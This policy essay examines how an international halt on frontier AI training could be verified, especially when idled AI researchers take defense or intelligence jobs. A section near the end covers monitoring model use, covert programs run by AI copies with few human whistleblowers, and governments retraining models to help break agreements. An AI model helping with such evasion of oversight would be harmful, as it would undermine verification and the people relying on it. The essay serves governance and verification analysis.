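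State-backed civilian laboratories would probably suit pretraining researchers best. In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with 1.75 trillion. Both were very large for their time, so China's state laboratories have had jobs much closer to frontier training than most at America's national laboratories.

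Citizenship requirements would also be less of an obstacle for Chinese agencies, since most of the country's frontier AI staff are presumably Chinese citizens. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist with state intelligence work, so engineers might find it harder to refuse than they would in the United States. It is unclear how often officials have used the law to make engineers work for them.

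### How each side would read the other's hiring

Some analysts are already inclined to read secrecy as evidence of a hidden AI program. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a huge Chinese military construction site may hide a data center. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert program would try to hide it. By that reasoning, the lack of evidence isn't reassuring. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence vendor Strider and the nonprofit SCSP, also links Chinese data centers to military ambitions.

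Chinese analysts also have reasons to suspect a covert US program. A US congressional commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) explores how the country could set up and secure such a project, based on more than 100 interviews, including some with intelligence professionals and AI researchers. If hundreds of former OpenAI and Google researchers then joined the Pentagon, a Chinese official could easily conclude that the project had begun, even though the paper isn't government policy.

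Some people in the weapons establishment don't want an AI race. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, proposes an official dialogue with China about military AI. The dialogue would build on the two countries' November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control.

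The more common such hiring is among honest governments, the less alarming it should look. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that the United States is cheating, and then learn that it has put 300 frontier staff in classified jobs. They expect 90 percent of cheating governments to do this. The news should raise their estimate to about 32 percent if 10 percent of honest governments would do the same, but only to about 6 percent if 80 percent would.

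These numbers are invented, but they show a real trade-off. If agencies routinely hired idled AI engineers, an honest government would attract less suspicion by doing so, but a cheating one would be harder to spot. Scher lists hiring among the things that financial intelligence might reveal about a covert project, and this clue would lose most of its value if every agency were recruiting former pretraining researchers. Military planners may not reason this way, though, and some would prepare for the worst even at 6 percent.

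### Unemployed experts

Supporters of absorption can reply that an unemployed expert is more dangerous than an employed one. The serious danger is that another government would hire her. She couldn't do much on her own, since she would need chips, colleagues and a willingness to risk prison. But Finke assumes that some countries outside the agreement would have a small but real ability to develop frontier AI, and a few experienced researchers could help them a lot.

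The United States faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed. It helped fund civilian research in the former Soviet states, and in 1992 it passed a law offering up to 750 visas to scientists from those states with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. A law like this for AI researchers might bring in people whom a country outside the halt would otherwise recruit.

The risk of foreign recruitment is a strong reason to help idled engineers but a weak reason to give them classified jobs. If the pay and the work were equally good, an unclassified job at Argonne would deter a researcher from joining a foreign recruiter about as well as a classified job at Livermore. Other governments could also see more of her work at Argonne.

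### Auditing declared posts

A government could also declare its AI posts and let foreign auditors check them. This is difficult, as an article in War on the Rocks explains, because giving one side more assurance can expose more of the other's secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves the first side in doubt.

A Pentagon engineer's job might be to connect language models to maintenance records. To confirm that this is her real job, a Chinese auditor would have to see her code and some of the data. The data might show which American aircraft can't fly. If the Pentagon removes those records, the auditor can't be sure what else it has removed.

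*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed topics. An auditor might ask whether an engineer had trained a general-purpose model since the halt, or knew anyone who had. This check is sensible and inexpensive, but a cheating government could prepare its staff for the questions. Audits would work much better at unclassified sites, where an auditor could follow up on an odd answer.

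### When AI does the research

The strongest reply is that governments may soon be able to cheat on a halt with few human researchers. Scher argues that most AI research today requires both experts and computing power, but will require only computing power once AI systems can do the research themselves. An agency could then run thousands of copies of a capable model on a secret cluster, rather than hire engineers who need security clearances.

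If he is right, which models an agency has and what it does with them will matter more than who employs the idled engineers. The Pentagon already has agreements to run commercial models on classified networks. Scher would have software check what people ask AI models to do, so that inspectors could catch anyone using them for banned research. On a classified network, those requests might contain military secrets.

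The draft treaty mostly limits training, based on a judgment in August 2025 that existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment may already be out of date. The draft warns that monitoring the use of more capable models would be harder and could become impossible, so governments have a reason to agree on a halt before AI can do most of the research.

Automation would also weaken the best check on covert programs. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the people in a secret project are the most likely source of leaks. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. A project with 20 people and thousands of copies of a model would have few potential whistleblowers.

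Developers could partly make up for this by training models to refuse to help violate international agreements. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government with its own copy of a model might also retrain it to cooperate, and would need people who knew how to do so.

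Automation would reduce the danger from hiring several thousand engineers, but not necessarily from hiring a few of the best. Someone would still have to set up the system and judge its results. As long as that was true, a small group of veterans could be more useful than before.

### A declared list of posts

Governments could make it safer for defense and intelligence agencies to hire former frontier researchers by listing every job these researchers hold there. An entry might give the person's employer, site and general duties, and whether she has access to a large computing cluster. Inspectors could compare the list with the names that companies credit on their models and ask about anyone missing from the list.

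A list of researchers would help inspectors even though it wouldn't directly reveal a hidden job. Leaving someone off it would be a violation, so an inspector who found an unlisted researcher at a secret site wouldn't have to prove what she was working on. The draft treaty would similarly require states to register chips and update the register every 90 days.

The main drawback is that the list would show foreign spies whom to recruit. Governments could send the names to a small technical office, but under the draft that office would share everything with Washington and Beijing. Intelligence agencies would probably refuse to name staff. They might accept a count of former frontier researchers at each site, which would still show whether 50 of them had gathered in one place.

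Governments could start before a treaty exists. In its *Summary* of the draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his coauthors work, describes a path that begins with the United States and China tracking their own AI research and sharing limited information. That information could include staff numbers.

### Limits on assignments

An agreement could also restrict where former frontier researchers work. For example, it might bar anyone who had worked on pretraining in the past five years from classified sites with more than 16 H100 chips. These researchers could still defend military networks or work at an open laboratory. Limiting how many people from the same company could work at one site would also help, if Luan is right that frontier training depends on close teamwork.

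Agencies would lose some excellent staff, and the engineers would lose some of the best-paid jobs still open to them. Officials would also have to decide whether someone who had spent six months cleaning pretraining data counted as a pretraining researcher. The rules might be hard to enforce without knowing who worked at classified sites, so they would work best with a declared list.

### Jobs in verification

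The engineers could instead help verify the halt. The draft treaty would require American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and approve each monitored training run, and the inspectors would need to understand the code. If there were 500 declared facilities and each country kept two inspectors at each, they would need 2,000 inspectors in total. The 1,000 American jobs would be enough for a quarter of the roughly 4,000 staff idled at American companies. The number of facilities is a guess, but even 100 would provide 200 American jobs.

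Other idled engineers could develop better monitoring tools at the national laboratories or elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that would need special hardware in data centers, plus a jointly verified data center where both sides could run sensitive checks without exposing each other's secrets.

Inspectors would learn how to avoid detection and could take that knowledge home. The host country might also suspect them of spying, with some reason, since American intelligence reportedly used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government in the 1990s. A halt agreement could require inspectors to wait several years before taking a classified job, but they would need enough pay to accept that.

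### No exemption at all

The strictest option would be to inspect military and intelligence computers the same way as everyone else's. This would close the gap that Article VII leaves, and no government could claim that its secret training program was allowed.

The obvious drawback is that the armed forces might persuade their governments not to sign. Finke thinks a state is more likely to break an agreement that takes away too much of its control over its own affairs. A compromise based on the chemical weapons treaty would allow each country one declared military AI site, with a fixed number of chips and resident inspectors. The country would give up some secrecy at that site and keep AI clusters above the limit out of all its other secret sites.

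For a laboratory like Livermore, that could mean moving some computers to another site and reserving others for simulation under strict technical limits.
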